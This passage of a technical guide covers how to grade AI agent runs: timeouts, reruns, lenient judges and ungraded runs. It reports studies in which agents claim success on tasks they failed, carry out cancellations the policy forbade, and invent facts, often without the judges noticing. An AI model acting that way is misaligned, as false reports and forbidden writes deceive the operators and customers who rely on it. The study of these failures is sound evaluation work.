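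Marking the run as failed isn't ideal for CoEvolve either, because a lost connection isn't evidence of whether the task is fit for training. Another attempt would provide some evidence.

For the shop's agent, these rules are safer than the note:

```
A timeout does not show whether a call went through.
Use the shop records to decide.
An invalid action changes nothing. Ignore it only if the agent
later made a valid call that did the same job.
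If the records are missing, write UNSURE.
```

### Sorting interrupted runs by cause

A program should sort interrupted runs before they go to the judge, because most of the evidence is error codes, step counts and raw replies.

| Cause | Evidence in the log | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure fault | network or server error, empty reply from the model provider, crashed machine, often in several runs at once | rerun up to a fixed number of times, then exclude and report |
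| Step or time limit | the step count or clock has reached the limit, with no earlier fault | check the final state, and fail the run if the task is incomplete |
| Invalid action | the model's raw reply contains text, but the software can't parse it or the tool rejects it | fail if the error kept the agent from completing the task |
| Agent gives up | a refusal or a "give up" call, with steps left | fail if the task was possible |
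| Impossible task | the tools or records offer no permitted way to the result | repair or remove the task for every agent, or make a justified refusal the expected outcome |

When the log shows "No valid action", the raw reply usually shows whether the network or the agent was at fault. An empty reply with a connection error suggests a network problem, while a paragraph of text without a call suggests an agent error. If the log keeps only that message, no one can tell later which it was.

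Infrastructure faults can be common. According to ZenML's database of case studies, Anthropic began an investigation after about 6% of tasks in an internal test failed because of machine errors unrelated to the model's ability. The test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

An agent can also cause a crash itself, for example by starting a program that needs far more memory than its machine has. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench addresses this by recalibrating the time, processing power and memory for each task. Its developers ran the tasks with generous resources and then looked for limits that didn't affect the scores. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the output limit, both of which come from the agent's model.

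The evaluation software can also make valid actions look invalid. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, rescored stored runs from tau2-bench with the benchmark's own command. The command didn't recognise the agent's name in four telecom files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to those tools returned a "not found" message. The command gave a warning for each call but continued, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. When one kind of invalid action suddenly appears in many runs, a developer should check the software before blaming the agents.

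### When to rerun

A rerun has to start from a fresh copy of the environment. Otherwise, order 4420 may already contain a purple shirt when the second attempt starts.

A rerun should also require evidence of a fault that kept the agent from continuing. If exchange_item times out once, the agent can continue, but it should read the order again before retrying, since otherwise it may charge the gift card twice. Handling a lost reply is part of the agent's task, and a rerun would hide how the agent handled it.

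Rerunning ordinary failures inflates the score. An agent that completes half its tasks would reach 75% if every failed run got a second, independent attempt. Evaluators should therefore fix the rerun rule in advance and apply the same rule to every agent.

A shop can't rerun a real conversation. If the connection drops, a program can check whether the exchange is in the records and, if it isn't, pass the case to an employee.

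### Runs without a final answer

*FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents with a limit of 15 steps. Its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, evaluates a run only if the agent stopped with an explicit answer. A run that reaches the limit without one counts as a failure without being judged. This saves money and prevents the judge from crediting a promising but unfinished search.

The rule is reasonable for these benchmarks because the agent has to report an answer or choose a product. The agent's prompt in FocusMem also warns it of the limit by counting down the remaining actions and requiring an answer when only one is left.

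Failing every run that times out would be a poor rule for the shirt exchange, because the support agent might exchange the shirt on its last permitted step and have no step left to tell the customer. The final state would be right, so whether the run passes should depend on whether the criteria require a closing message.

Yang and colleagues likewise treat a run as a failure if it exceeds 30 steps on AppWorld or BFCL. If the software counts each empty reply as a step, ten timeouts leave the agent only 20 steps for the task, and a network fault can look like the agent's failure. A log should therefore count faults separately from the agent's actions.

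Advani, by contrast, excluded 3,120 AppWorld runs that had no status. An agent in AppWorld can write "success" or "fail" to a status field when it finishes, and Advani describes the runs without a status as agents that stopped partway through. Excluding them suits a study of false claims, because an agent that never reported a result made no claim to check. But a success rate shouldn't exclude these runs just because the status is missing. Otherwise, an agent that often stopped partway would look better than one that kept trying and failed.

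### How 15 timeouts change the result

Suppose the support agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 60 and fails 25, and the other 15 runs time out because of network faults.

| Treatment of the 15 timeouts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Exclude them | 60 / 85 | 70.6% |
| Rerun them, with 9 successes and 6 failures | 69 / 100 | 69% |
| Let a judge credit the agent's intent in 12 of them | 72 / 100 | 72% |

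The first figure measures the whole service, including the network. A shop needs it to know how many customers got their shirts. But it is a misleading measure of the agent, because the same agent would score higher on a better network.

Excluding the timeouts assumes the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. That is doubtful when long tasks are more likely to time out because the connection has more time to fail. In the example, the agent completed 60% of the rerun tasks and 70.6% of the tasks that weren't interrupted.

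The reruns give the best estimate of the agent's ability because every task gets a real attempt. The judge's 72% isn't a reasonable approximation, even though it is only three points higher. If the 15 timeouts came before any exchange, the 12 that the judge credited are all false passes.

The choice of how to count timeouts can also reverse a ranking. Say a second agent completes 65 tasks, fails 33 and has 2 timeouts. It leads by 65% to 60% if timeouts count as failures, but trails by 66.3% to 70.6% if they are excluded. Publishing all three counts for each agent lets readers calculate the rates both ways.

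### Websites that block the agent

On the open web, an obstacle can make a task temporarily or permanently impossible. Before their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues looked for such tasks by having a reference agent attempt every task in three live-web benchmarks. A language model then reviewed each failed run to check whether the website had stopped the agent.

The reviewing model's prompt lists seven kinds of obstacle:

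- a site that doesn't load
- a login wall
- a test for human visitors (CAPTCHA)
- a refusal by the site's firewall
- a regional block
- an advertisement that takes the browser to another site
- a pop-up window that the site opened unprompted

The model receives up to 12 steps, each with the action and the screenshot that followed. It needs this sequence to tell, for example, whether a window covering the page is an advertisement or the normal result of clicking "Add to cart". Wrong clicks, loops, running out of steps and landing on pages that don't contain the answer count as the agent's errors. The model is instructed to keep the task when it is unsure.

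This removed 45 of 643 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark and 34 of 300 from Online-Mind2Web, so every agent faced the same remaining tasks. That is better than excluding blocked runs one agent at a time, which would leave each agent with a different and possibly easier set.

A single screening can miss obstacles because the reference agent may fail before it reaches a login wall, or a site that worked during the screening may block a later agent. Runs that meet an obstacle not seen during the screening still need a separate label.

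### ToolEval and the tasks it excused

*ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEval, in which ChatGPT judges the runs and decides during scoring which tasks were impossible. ToolEval was built for ToolBench, a collection of tasks that use 16,464 real APIs from an online marketplace. Qin, Liang and colleagues considered fixed reference solutions impractical because the APIs changed over time and each task had many possible solutions.

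Under the written rules, a task is solvable if, for example, at least one of the available tools might help. It is unsolvable if all the tools are irrelevant or the request contains invalid information, such as a false email address. The agent ends its run by either giving a final answer or giving up.

| How the run ended | Solvable task | Unsolvable task |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that fully resolves the request | pass | pass |
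| Giving up or refusing after trying all the APIs without getting useful information | pass | pass |
| Giving up after only a few calls, or despite useful information | fail | pass |
| An invented claim of success | fail | fail |
| An answer that the judge can't assess | unsure | no rule given |

ChatGPT judged each run at least four times, and the majority decided. Its pass verdicts agreed with human annotators' in 87.1% of cases.

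That figure shows that the judge and the annotators mostly reached the same verdicts, but not that passed runs completed their tasks. Under these rules, a pass means that the agent either did what the user asked or had a valid reason for not doing it, and in the second case the user still has no answer.

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pass rate was even more lenient than the written rules, because it counted every task judged unsolvable as a pass, whatever the agent answered. With *N* unsolvable tasks, *S* solved and *U* unsolved, the pass rate is (*N* + *S*) / (*N* + *S* + *U*). Leaving out the unsolvable tasks gives *S* / (*S* + *U*).

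| Unsolvable | Solved | Unsolved | Pass rate with unsolvable tasks | Share of solvable tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 35 | 35 | 65% | 50% |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 50% |

An agent could even raise its pass rate by choosing worse tools. In ToolBench, a search program may first select a few APIs from the full collection, and the judge then decides whether the task is solvable with those APIs. If the program selects a weather API for a question about flights, the task counts as unsolvable and the run passes. In *AnyTool*, Du, Wei and Zhang (2024) selected APIs at random, and the pass rate was 99.0%.

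Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary agents. They ran the same 200 tasks three times with each of two search strategies, one of which let the agent backtrack and try another path. The same tasks should be solvable under both strategies.

| Three runs with each strategy | Single path | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged solvable | 151 to 168 | 116 to 132 |
| Answers judged to solve the task | 16 to 20 | 17 to 22 |
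| Pass rate | 31.5% to 37.5% | 46.5% to 55.0% |

Backtracking seemed to raise the pass rate considerably, but the number of solved answers barely changed. Most of the gain came from the judge declaring more tasks unsolvable.

### Two ways to repair the benchmark

Du and colleagues reviewed all the tasks by hand and kept only those that some API in the full collection could solve. They removed tasks that lacked essential details, such as a phone number, contained invented web addresses, named a particular API or were too broad to evaluate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later used the filtered set in *EcoAct* and listed the size of each part. The parts add up to 632 of the original 1,100 tasks.

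On the remaining tasks, GPT-4 judges only whether the agent's solution resolves the request. An agent that selects useless APIs now fails, which is right because finding the right tool is part of the task.

The filter had a large effect on the scores. On one part of the benchmark, Du and colleagues' agent solved 37.0% of the original 200 tasks (about 74) and 58.9% of the 107 that remained (about 63). If both figures come from the same runs, GPT-4 had counted about 11 of the removed tasks as solved. Some of these may have been possible but too broad. Others may be false passes, which a person could look for by reviewing those runs.

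Guo and colleagues had three models vote once on which of the 1,100 tasks were solvable and kept 765. This costs less than a manual review and gives every agent the same task list, but the list is less reliable. On 100 solvability questions, the three models matched the human labels 71% to 82% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-3.5, the model used for the original pass rate.

The researchers also dealt with APIs that had stopped working. When they checked the collection, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Their replacement server looks for a stored reply to the same call, then tries the real API. If neither works, it has GPT-4 invent a plausible reply from the API's documentation. When the researchers disabled half of the tools that had still worked, scores stayed nearly constant with this server but fell considerably without it.

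A stable score can still be inaccurate. A simulated reply may list a purple shirt that the shop has never sold, so the judge can check only whether the agent used the reply correctly. Stored replies work better for read calls than for write calls. The server looks them up by tool, API and parameters, so a second get_order call would still return the blue shirt after a successful exchange. Tasks that change records need a test environment with a working database.

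Some impossible tasks belong in a benchmark because a good agent has to recognise them. If a customer asks for a purple shirt in size S and it is out of stock, the agent should check the stock, tell the customer and change nothing. These tasks need a separate score because an agent that refuses every request would get 100% on them and 0% on the others, which could average out to a respectable overall score.

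### Runs that nobody graded

An agent may also finish a run that the evaluator never sees. Liu found this on HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes results for tau-bench's airline tasks. HAL ran nine models both with Tool-Calling, software written for these tasks, and with Generalist, a general-purpose alternative. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling.

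Most of that gap came from how runs ended. Tau-bench grades a run only if the agent makes a closing call, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often sent a last message and quit without waiting for the customer. The grader then never started, and the software gave the run a score of zero. Tau-bench graded 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51% of the Generalist runs.

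Liu replayed the recorded calls from the ungraded runs and applied tau-bench's own rule, without having to rerun the agents. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the two closed.

Some of the passes added by the correction may not have been good runs. Most came from tasks in which the agent only had to look something up, and tau-bench passes those if the database is unchanged. On tasks that required a write call, the pass rate rose less, from 28% to 33%. But all 23 ungraded runs that passed on those tasks contained the required write call, so the leaderboard had recorded completed tasks as failures.

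HAL's maintainers reproduced the finding and added a notice that the Generalist scores are lower bounds. They had not changed the stored scores by early November 2026.

A judge can't prevent this error if the software never calls it. The remedy is to report the graded fraction, the number of runs that reached the evaluator divided by the number started. Liu points out that "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers at once. FocusMem's rule for unfinished runs also leaves some without a judge's verdict, but that rule is stated, whereas HAL's zeros looked like ordinary failures.

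Agent evaluations rarely report how many runs failed, were interrupted or were skipped. *Rollout Cards* (Masters and Liu, 2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents and found none that reported these counts next to the main score. Rescoring stored outputs with only the reporting rule changed moved scores by as much as 20.9 percentage points and reversed some rankings of leading models.

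For the support agent with 15 timeouts, a complete report needs only a few lines:

```
Tasks started:                     100
Interrupted by network faults:      15 (all rerun once)
Graded after reruns:               100
Completed:                          69
Failed:                             31
Excluded:                            0
Success rate:                       69%
Success rate without reruns:        60% (timeouts count as failures)
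```

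## False passes: failed runs that judges accept

Several studies from 2026 measured how often judges accept failed runs, such as a run in which a support agent announces an exchange it never made. One judge accepted about nine in ten failed runs, while another caught every planted error of four kinds. The models and tasks differed, but so did the evidence the judges saw and the checks their prompts included.

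### How often agents wrongly report success

Advani took 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight model families from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The benchmark had scored 1,730 of them as failures. To find out in which of the failed runs the agent had claimed to be finished, Advani searched the agents' last messages for phrases that signal completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set") and phrases that signal an admission of failure or a handover ("I cannot", "unable to process", a transfer to a human).

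| Phrases in the last message | Label | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| completion only | false success | 616 (35.6%) |
| admission or handover only | honest failure | 753 (43.5%) |
| both or neither | ambiguous | 361 (20.9%) |

The patterns are crude. For example, they count "Your request has been denied" as a claim of completion. Still, a person who reviewed 200 of the runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels, though this review excluded the ambiguous runs.

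False successes made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. In telecom tasks the simulated customer can also check whether the problem is solved, which may discourage agents from falsely claiming success. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one such domain and 15 cases. The share of false successes also varied by agent, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

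On AppWorld, the labels come from the agent's status field, so they don't depend on wording. All 1,879 runs in this part of the study failed the benchmark's tests, but the agent reported success in 1,425 of them (75.8%). The agents used older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani left out two agent designs that reported success every time they finished, and including them would have raised the share.

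Agents that control robots also claim to have completed tasks they failed. In *RUIBench* (2026), this happened in 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's.

### Five judges and six prompts

Advani tested the judges on about 295 of the tau2-bench runs, split roughly evenly between false successes, honest failures and real successes. Each judge output a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a failure score. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a random false success gets a higher failure score than a random real success.

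| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| the run without the agent's last message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| the run and a five-point checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| the run without any agent messages | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
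| the run, to review turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| the run and the full task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

No setting scored above 0.65, and many were close to guessing. The specification should have made the task much easier, because it included the expected actions and the evaluation criteria. When judges saw the whole run, adding the specification raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632 and GPT-4o's from 0.488 to 0.529, which was not enough to make them reliable, and left Llama's unchanged. Advani concludes that judges have enough information but fail to use it, based on comparing Sonnet's 0.632 with its 0.640, but the 0.640 comes from the prompt without the last message rather than the whole run.

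The strongest judge's recall of 13% also looks worse than it is. About 45% of the runs in that comparison were false successes, so a perfect judge that flagged one run in ten could have caught only 22% of them.

All five judges are also more than a year old. Sonnet, the newest, did best with every prompt, so the ceiling of 0.65 may not apply to current models.

### Is the closing message to blame?

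Advani attributes this to judges treating a confident closing message as evidence. Three of the judges gave runs with completion claims a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs in which the agent admitted failure. When Advani compared false successes with honest failures, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30 for every judge and each of the first five prompts, which means the judges usually gave the false successes lower failure scores. A perfect judge would have scored both kinds of run alike, with an AUROC of about 0.5, because both had failed.

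Wording can't fully explain the difference, though, because the difference remained when the judges saw none of the agent's messages. Honest failures may look different in other ways. For example, if an agent gives up and transfers the customer to a colleague, the calls show the transfer.

A more direct test changed only the wording of the agent's last message and left the calls and replies the same. GPT-4o rewrote this message in 50 honest failures to match the style of a successful agent. For example, "I'm unable to process this refund" became a statement that the refund had gone through. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 (24%) of the 45 runs in which the agent had explicitly admitted failure. A confident message can therefore mislead a judge, as a false statement about a filter did in AgentRewardBench, though it didn't in most of these runs.

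Removing the last message helped four of the five judges, by between 0.004 and 0.076, and made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. The checklist had even less effect. One of its questions was whether the agent had executed "all required tool calls", but it didn't name them, so a judge that has wrongly concluded the agent finished can answer yes without checking anything new. For the shirt, a better question is which reply shows that exchange_item succeeded for a purple shirt in size S.

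### What the AppWorld result measures

The best AUROC on AppWorld was 0.537, which GPT-4o reached with a prompt that included the task and a note that an agent can't change anything if it only reads data. This test doesn't measure false passes, although its result looks like even stronger evidence against judges than the tau2-bench result.

Advani gave three judges 100 false successes and 100 honest failures and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The correct answer was no every time. A judge that always answered no with the same confidence would make no mistakes but have an AUROC of 0.5. Counting how many runs each judge passed would have been more informative.

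The judges also had little to work with. They saw the type and endpoint of each call, such as "GET_amazon_cart", without parameters or replies.

Advani attributes the low scores to a preference for long sequences of calls, but does not measure this preference. On the easiest tasks, false successes averaged 23 calls and honest failures averaged 37, so a judge that favoured long sequences would have found the honest failures more convincing. Extra instructions had opposite effects on different judges. With the task and the note, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.537, while Sonnet's fell from 0.368 to 0.274.

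### A consistent judge that passes almost everything

A judge can give the same verdict each time and still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran two agents, built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, on 90 airline and retail tasks from tau2-bench. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of four sets of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 runs. GPT-4.1-mini then judged each run twice. The judge was given the customer's instructions and a shortened transcript with the calls and replies, but not the company's policy or the target state.

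| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench passes | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| tau2-bench fails | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of the runs, but it matched the benchmark on only 56.2%. A program that passed every run would always give the same verdict and would match the benchmark on 53.4%. Asking the same judge again is therefore a poor test of whether its verdict is right.

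The benchmark is sometimes wrong too, so the 929 disagreements aren't all false passes. To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave it unchanged. Before discussing their answers, they agreed on the first question in 84% of cases.

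Im weighted these labels to represent all 2,160 runs and published each evaluator's errors as shares of all runs. The table converts those shares into precision, recall and specificity for judging whether the agent handled the request correctly. All the judges in the table saw the full transcript. The last column covers the labelled runs in which the agent made a write call that the policy forbade.

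| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Forbidden writes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench's own score | 87% | 80% | 84% | 0 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 98% | 11% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 60% | 100% | 11% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 91% | 23% | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61% | 92% | 21% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 77% | 70% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 100% | 26% | 100% | 0 of 11 |

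GPT-4.1-mini rejected only 11% of the runs that the annotators considered failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, rejected 70% of them, but it also rejected more of the correct runs. Results from one small judge therefore don't show the limit of what judges can do.

The benchmark's errors also matter for studies that use its score as the truth. Annotators found that about a quarter of the runs it failed were correct. If the same is true of Advani's runs, some of the "false successes" were real, and a judge was right to pass them. Counting those passes as errors would lower the judge's measured AUROC.

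### Eleven forbidden writes

In one of Im's airline runs, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent called cancel_reservation anyway. The call succeeded, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run.

A judge without the policy can't know that the cancellation was forbidden, so this is partly a problem of missing evidence. But the policy didn't help GPT-4.1-mini or GPT-4.1. The length of the transcript wasn't the main problem either. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 runs when it read the shortened version and 10 when it read everything. (A program that only checked whether a write had occurred when none was expected caught all 11.)

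The policy made GPT-5.6 Sol too strict. It failed all 11 runs with forbidden writes, but also 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered fully correct, up from 11 without the policy.

One possible reason is that the judge and the annotators applied different standards. The annotators had agreed to count a run as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. A judge that receives the whole policy and must return a single verdict may fail a run for any breach. To avoid this, the shop's prompt lists the few rules that affect the verdict and has other breaches recorded separately, but nobody has tested whether that would have helped here. People also found policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators agreed in only 74% of cases, even after they had clarified the standard.

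Judges also accept runs in which a necessary write is missing. In one retail run, a safeguard rejected a legitimate order change five times because its shortened evidence didn't include the order's status. The run ended without the change, and the judge passed it.

With only 11 cases, the share of forbidden writes that a judge passes is very uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to more than three quarters. But the difference between 11 and 0 with the policy is too large to be chance.

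### Satisfied customers with unchanged orders

A simulated customer on tau2-bench asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to purple, size S. The agent left one pending order unchanged but reported that "both modifications" were complete, and the customer ended the conversation satisfied. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports that people gave this conversation 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction. Two LLM judges, one of which could see the agent's API calls, gave it 7.

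To find out whether satisfaction is related to success, the researchers had three people rate 150 tau2-bench conversations, showing them only the messages between the customer and the agent. The researchers also ran two kinds of LLM judge on about 3,700 runs by 25 agents. One played the customer and saw the same messages as the human raters. The other played a supervisor, saw the agent's API calls and the customer's goal, and was told to prioritize company policy and whether the agent had resolved the request.

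| Rater | Failures among runs rated 5 or higher | Failures among all runs |
|---|---|---|
| People, messages only | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| LLM as customer, messages only | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| LLM as supervisor, with calls and goal | 20.0% | 40.2% |

Conversations that satisfied people were no less likely to be failures. The researchers also deliberately weakened some agents, and one that had to stop after six steps completed no tasks. People still gave its conversations an average rating of 4.64, higher than the same model received without this limit at its three best settings (3.24 to 4.15). Each step looked helpful, and the raters couldn't see that the final step was missing.

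The supervisor's ratings were much more useful, but the comparison doesn't show whether the calls or the instructions made the difference, because the judges differed in both. The supervisor also did worse on the 150 runs that people had rated, many of which came from weakened agents. Among these runs, 48% of those that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted and 51% of those that GPT-5.5 accepted had failed. Bodhwani and colleagues treated tau2-bench's score as correct, so errors in that score also affect these figures.

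The unchanged T-shirt order is an example of partial completion, which Wang and colleagues also found among the false passes of phone-agent judges. Twelve of the agent's 13 calls were correct, so the run looked good overall. To notice the mistake, a judge has to list every pending T-shirt order and find a successful write for each. A prompt can require this list before the verdict, and a program can compare the number of orders with the number of writes.

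### Errors within a turn and across turns

A coffee company in Singapore uses an agent that takes orders in English and Mandarin. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compares the agent's automated checks with human reviews of complete conversations. The conversations were generated for testing, with scenarios such as large orders and dietary restrictions.

In one batch, the automated checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that reviewers found (22%). With so few problems, the true share caught could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a separate batch of 100 conversations, the checks flagged none, but the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

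The researchers also sorted the problems by how much of the conversation a judge needs to see. Their ratings of how well the judge catches each type are rough categories, not measured rates.

| Problem | Evidence needed | How often the judge catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent invents a statistic | one turn | sometimes |
| The agent replies in the wrong language | one turn | sometimes |
| The agent quotes a wrong total | one turn and the cart | rarely |
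| The cart contains an item nobody ordered | several turns | rarely |
| The agent orders without a clear confirmation, or ignores one | several turns | very rarely |
| The customer says "never mind", but the agent still acts as if it had handed over the case | whole conversation | almost never |
| "Confirm my order" refers to an earlier offer that the agent has lost track of | whole conversation | almost never |

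In one conversation, a customer who already had items in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's final reply may look polite, and the judge can detect the mistake only by comparing the allergy with the items the customer chose earlier.

But the figure of zero defects out of 23 doesn't measure what the judge noticed, because the software that decided whether a conversation passed never read the judge's scores or notes. The judge scored conversations for the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The software reported a failure only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or violated a fixed rule.

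The judge wrote bug notes on 125 of 220 conversations, and the software passed all 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the order confirmation. The judge had no category for such problems and filed 113 of them under brand voice. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the judge often detects the defect but the system discards the finding.

This may be too generous to the judge. It wrote notes on 57% of the conversations, whereas two people who independently reviewed a sample of 80 found defects in 9 (11%) and 15 (19%). The people may have missed some defects, but many of the judge's notes could be false alarms. If so, connecting the notes to the verdict would replace false passes with false fails. The researchers propose this connection, new categories for state and confirmation, and a record of how the cart changes between turns, but they haven't tested any of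 these changes.

A developer can look for this kind of fault by planting one obvious failure, such as a missing exchange_item call, and checking whether the final report shows it.

### Changes to the evidence and the prompt

Mohammadi separated the effect of evidence from that of instructions by planting single errors in correct runs of the simulated refund desk. Four kinds of error left the agent's final reply unchanged, such as refunding the right amount without the required eligibility check. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

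| What the judge saw | What it had to check | Faulty runs flagged minus correct originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| request and final reply | the reply | 0 points |
| the whole run | the reply | 69 points |
| the whole run | each step | 100 points |

The first result is zero because the judge's input was the same with and without the error. Showing the judge the steps accounted for most of the improvement, and telling it to check them accounted for the rest. With both changes, the judge caught every error of these four kinds and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

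The same judge did badly when the only error was a promise the agent invented in its final reply. Mohammadi used four such promises. The judge caught one every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. An instruction to check each step may lead a judge to overlook the final message, so the prompt should also ask it to compare every promise with the policy and the replies. Real failures are likely to be harder to catch, because the planted errors were simple and each run contained only one.

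Agents also invent answers when working on websites. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent attributed a statement about burnout to the medical site WebMD, though the statement never appeared on the screen. The agent's search had found only loosely related pages, but its answer sounded plausible because of the model's existing knowledge of the subject.

One judge first lists the text and visual details in the agent's screenshots, then checks whether the list supports the agent's claims. With the same judge model and runs, the judge agreed with human labels 89% to 97% of the time when it made the list first and 58% to 72% when it worked directly from the screenshots. These figures count both false passes and false fails as disagreements. The list can omit important evidence. In one case, it left out a detail in a product photo that supported the agent's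 answer.

A separate judge can sometimes recognise a failure that the agent overlooked. In *RUIBench*, a new judge saw only the last images the agent had received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. The test covered only false claims, so it doesn't show how often the judge would reject a true one.

*AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges on tool calls, found that all judges levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy on hard requests when they had no reference answer, regardless of model size. Giving judges a structured list of criteria improved agreement by up to 6.5 points, but giving them a reference answer sometimes reduced it.

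### Causes of false passes and attempted fixes

| Cause | Sign in the log | Change | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge believes the agent's closing message | the agent reports a change, but no successful write precedes the message | Advani removed the last message | slightly, for four of five judges |
| The checklist is too general | the judge ticks every item without naming a call or record | Advani added five general questions | hardly, and one judge got worse |
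| The judge sees only the reply | the judge's input contains no calls or tool replies | Mohammadi showed the whole run and asked for a check of each step | yes, for errors in the steps, but it still missed most invented promises |
| The judge doesn't know the company's rules | a write succeeded although the policy required a refusal | Im added the policy | no for two older models; the newest caught all 11 cases but failed most correct runs |
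| Software shortens the transcript | a mark shows where text is missing | Im supplied the full transcript | hardly |
| The agent completes only part of the task | there are fewer successful writes than requested changes | Bodhwani and colleagues showed the calls and asked whether the agent had resolved the request | fewer false passes overall, but the judge still gave the T-shirt run full marks |
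| The agent invents an answer | no page or tool reply contains the claimed fact | Nam and colleagues had the judge list the evidence first | yes, agreement with people rose to 89–97% |
| The error spans several turns | the cart or order contradicts something the customer said earlier | Zhang and colleagues proposed showing how the cart changes | not tested |
| The system ignores what the judge noticed | a note describes a defect, but the run passes | Zhang and colleagues proposed new categories that affect the verdict | not tested, and may cause false fails |

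## False fails and unstable verdicts

A stricter judge makes fewer false passes, but it may start rejecting completed work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did once it received the airline's policy. A support agent that exchanged the right shirt can fail because the judge overlooked the evidence or because the expected outcome was wrong. A judge can also fail a run on the first reading and pass it on the second. Code checks are more repeatable, but they reject completed runs too, as Lù and colleagues found on web tasks.

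### Thirty judges of phone agents

The phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues has the most detailed evidence on why judges reject completed runs. The researchers ran four agents on 289 tasks from six benchmarks, covering 59 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the resulting 931 runs, with two to four students reviewing each run. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

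Combining six judging methods with five models gave 30 judges. Five of the methods came from earlier benchmarks, including two from A3. One A3 method uses only the last screen, and the other splits the task into subgoals and requires the agent to complete all of them. Wang and colleagues designed the sixth method, a simple judge that receives the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots.

The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Their recall varied much more, from 61.9% to 98.2%, so the strictest judge rejected 38% of the completed runs and the most lenient rejected 2%.

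| Benchmark | Runs | Most accurate judge | Its accuracy | Accuracy of the judge that did best on the other five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench | 220 | SPA-Bench method, GPT-5-mini | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| AndroidWorld | 205 | AgentRewardBench method, Gemini 3 Flash | 95.1% | 90.6% |
| A3 | 154 | SPA-Bench method, GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| AndroidArena | 151 | SPA-Bench method, GPT-5-mini (tied) | 92.1% | 92.1% |
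| B-MoCA | 123 | simple judge, GPT-5-mini | 91.9% | 90.2% |
| AndroidLab | 78 | AndroidArena method, Gemini 3 Flash | 98.7% | 94.9% |

The last column is the better guide to new tasks, because picking the best of 30 judges after seeing the results makes the winner look better than it is. A judge chosen on five benchmarks was on average 2.2 points behind the best one on the sixth. A badly chosen judge would fall much further behind, since the 30 judges differed by 15 to 23 points on each benchmark.

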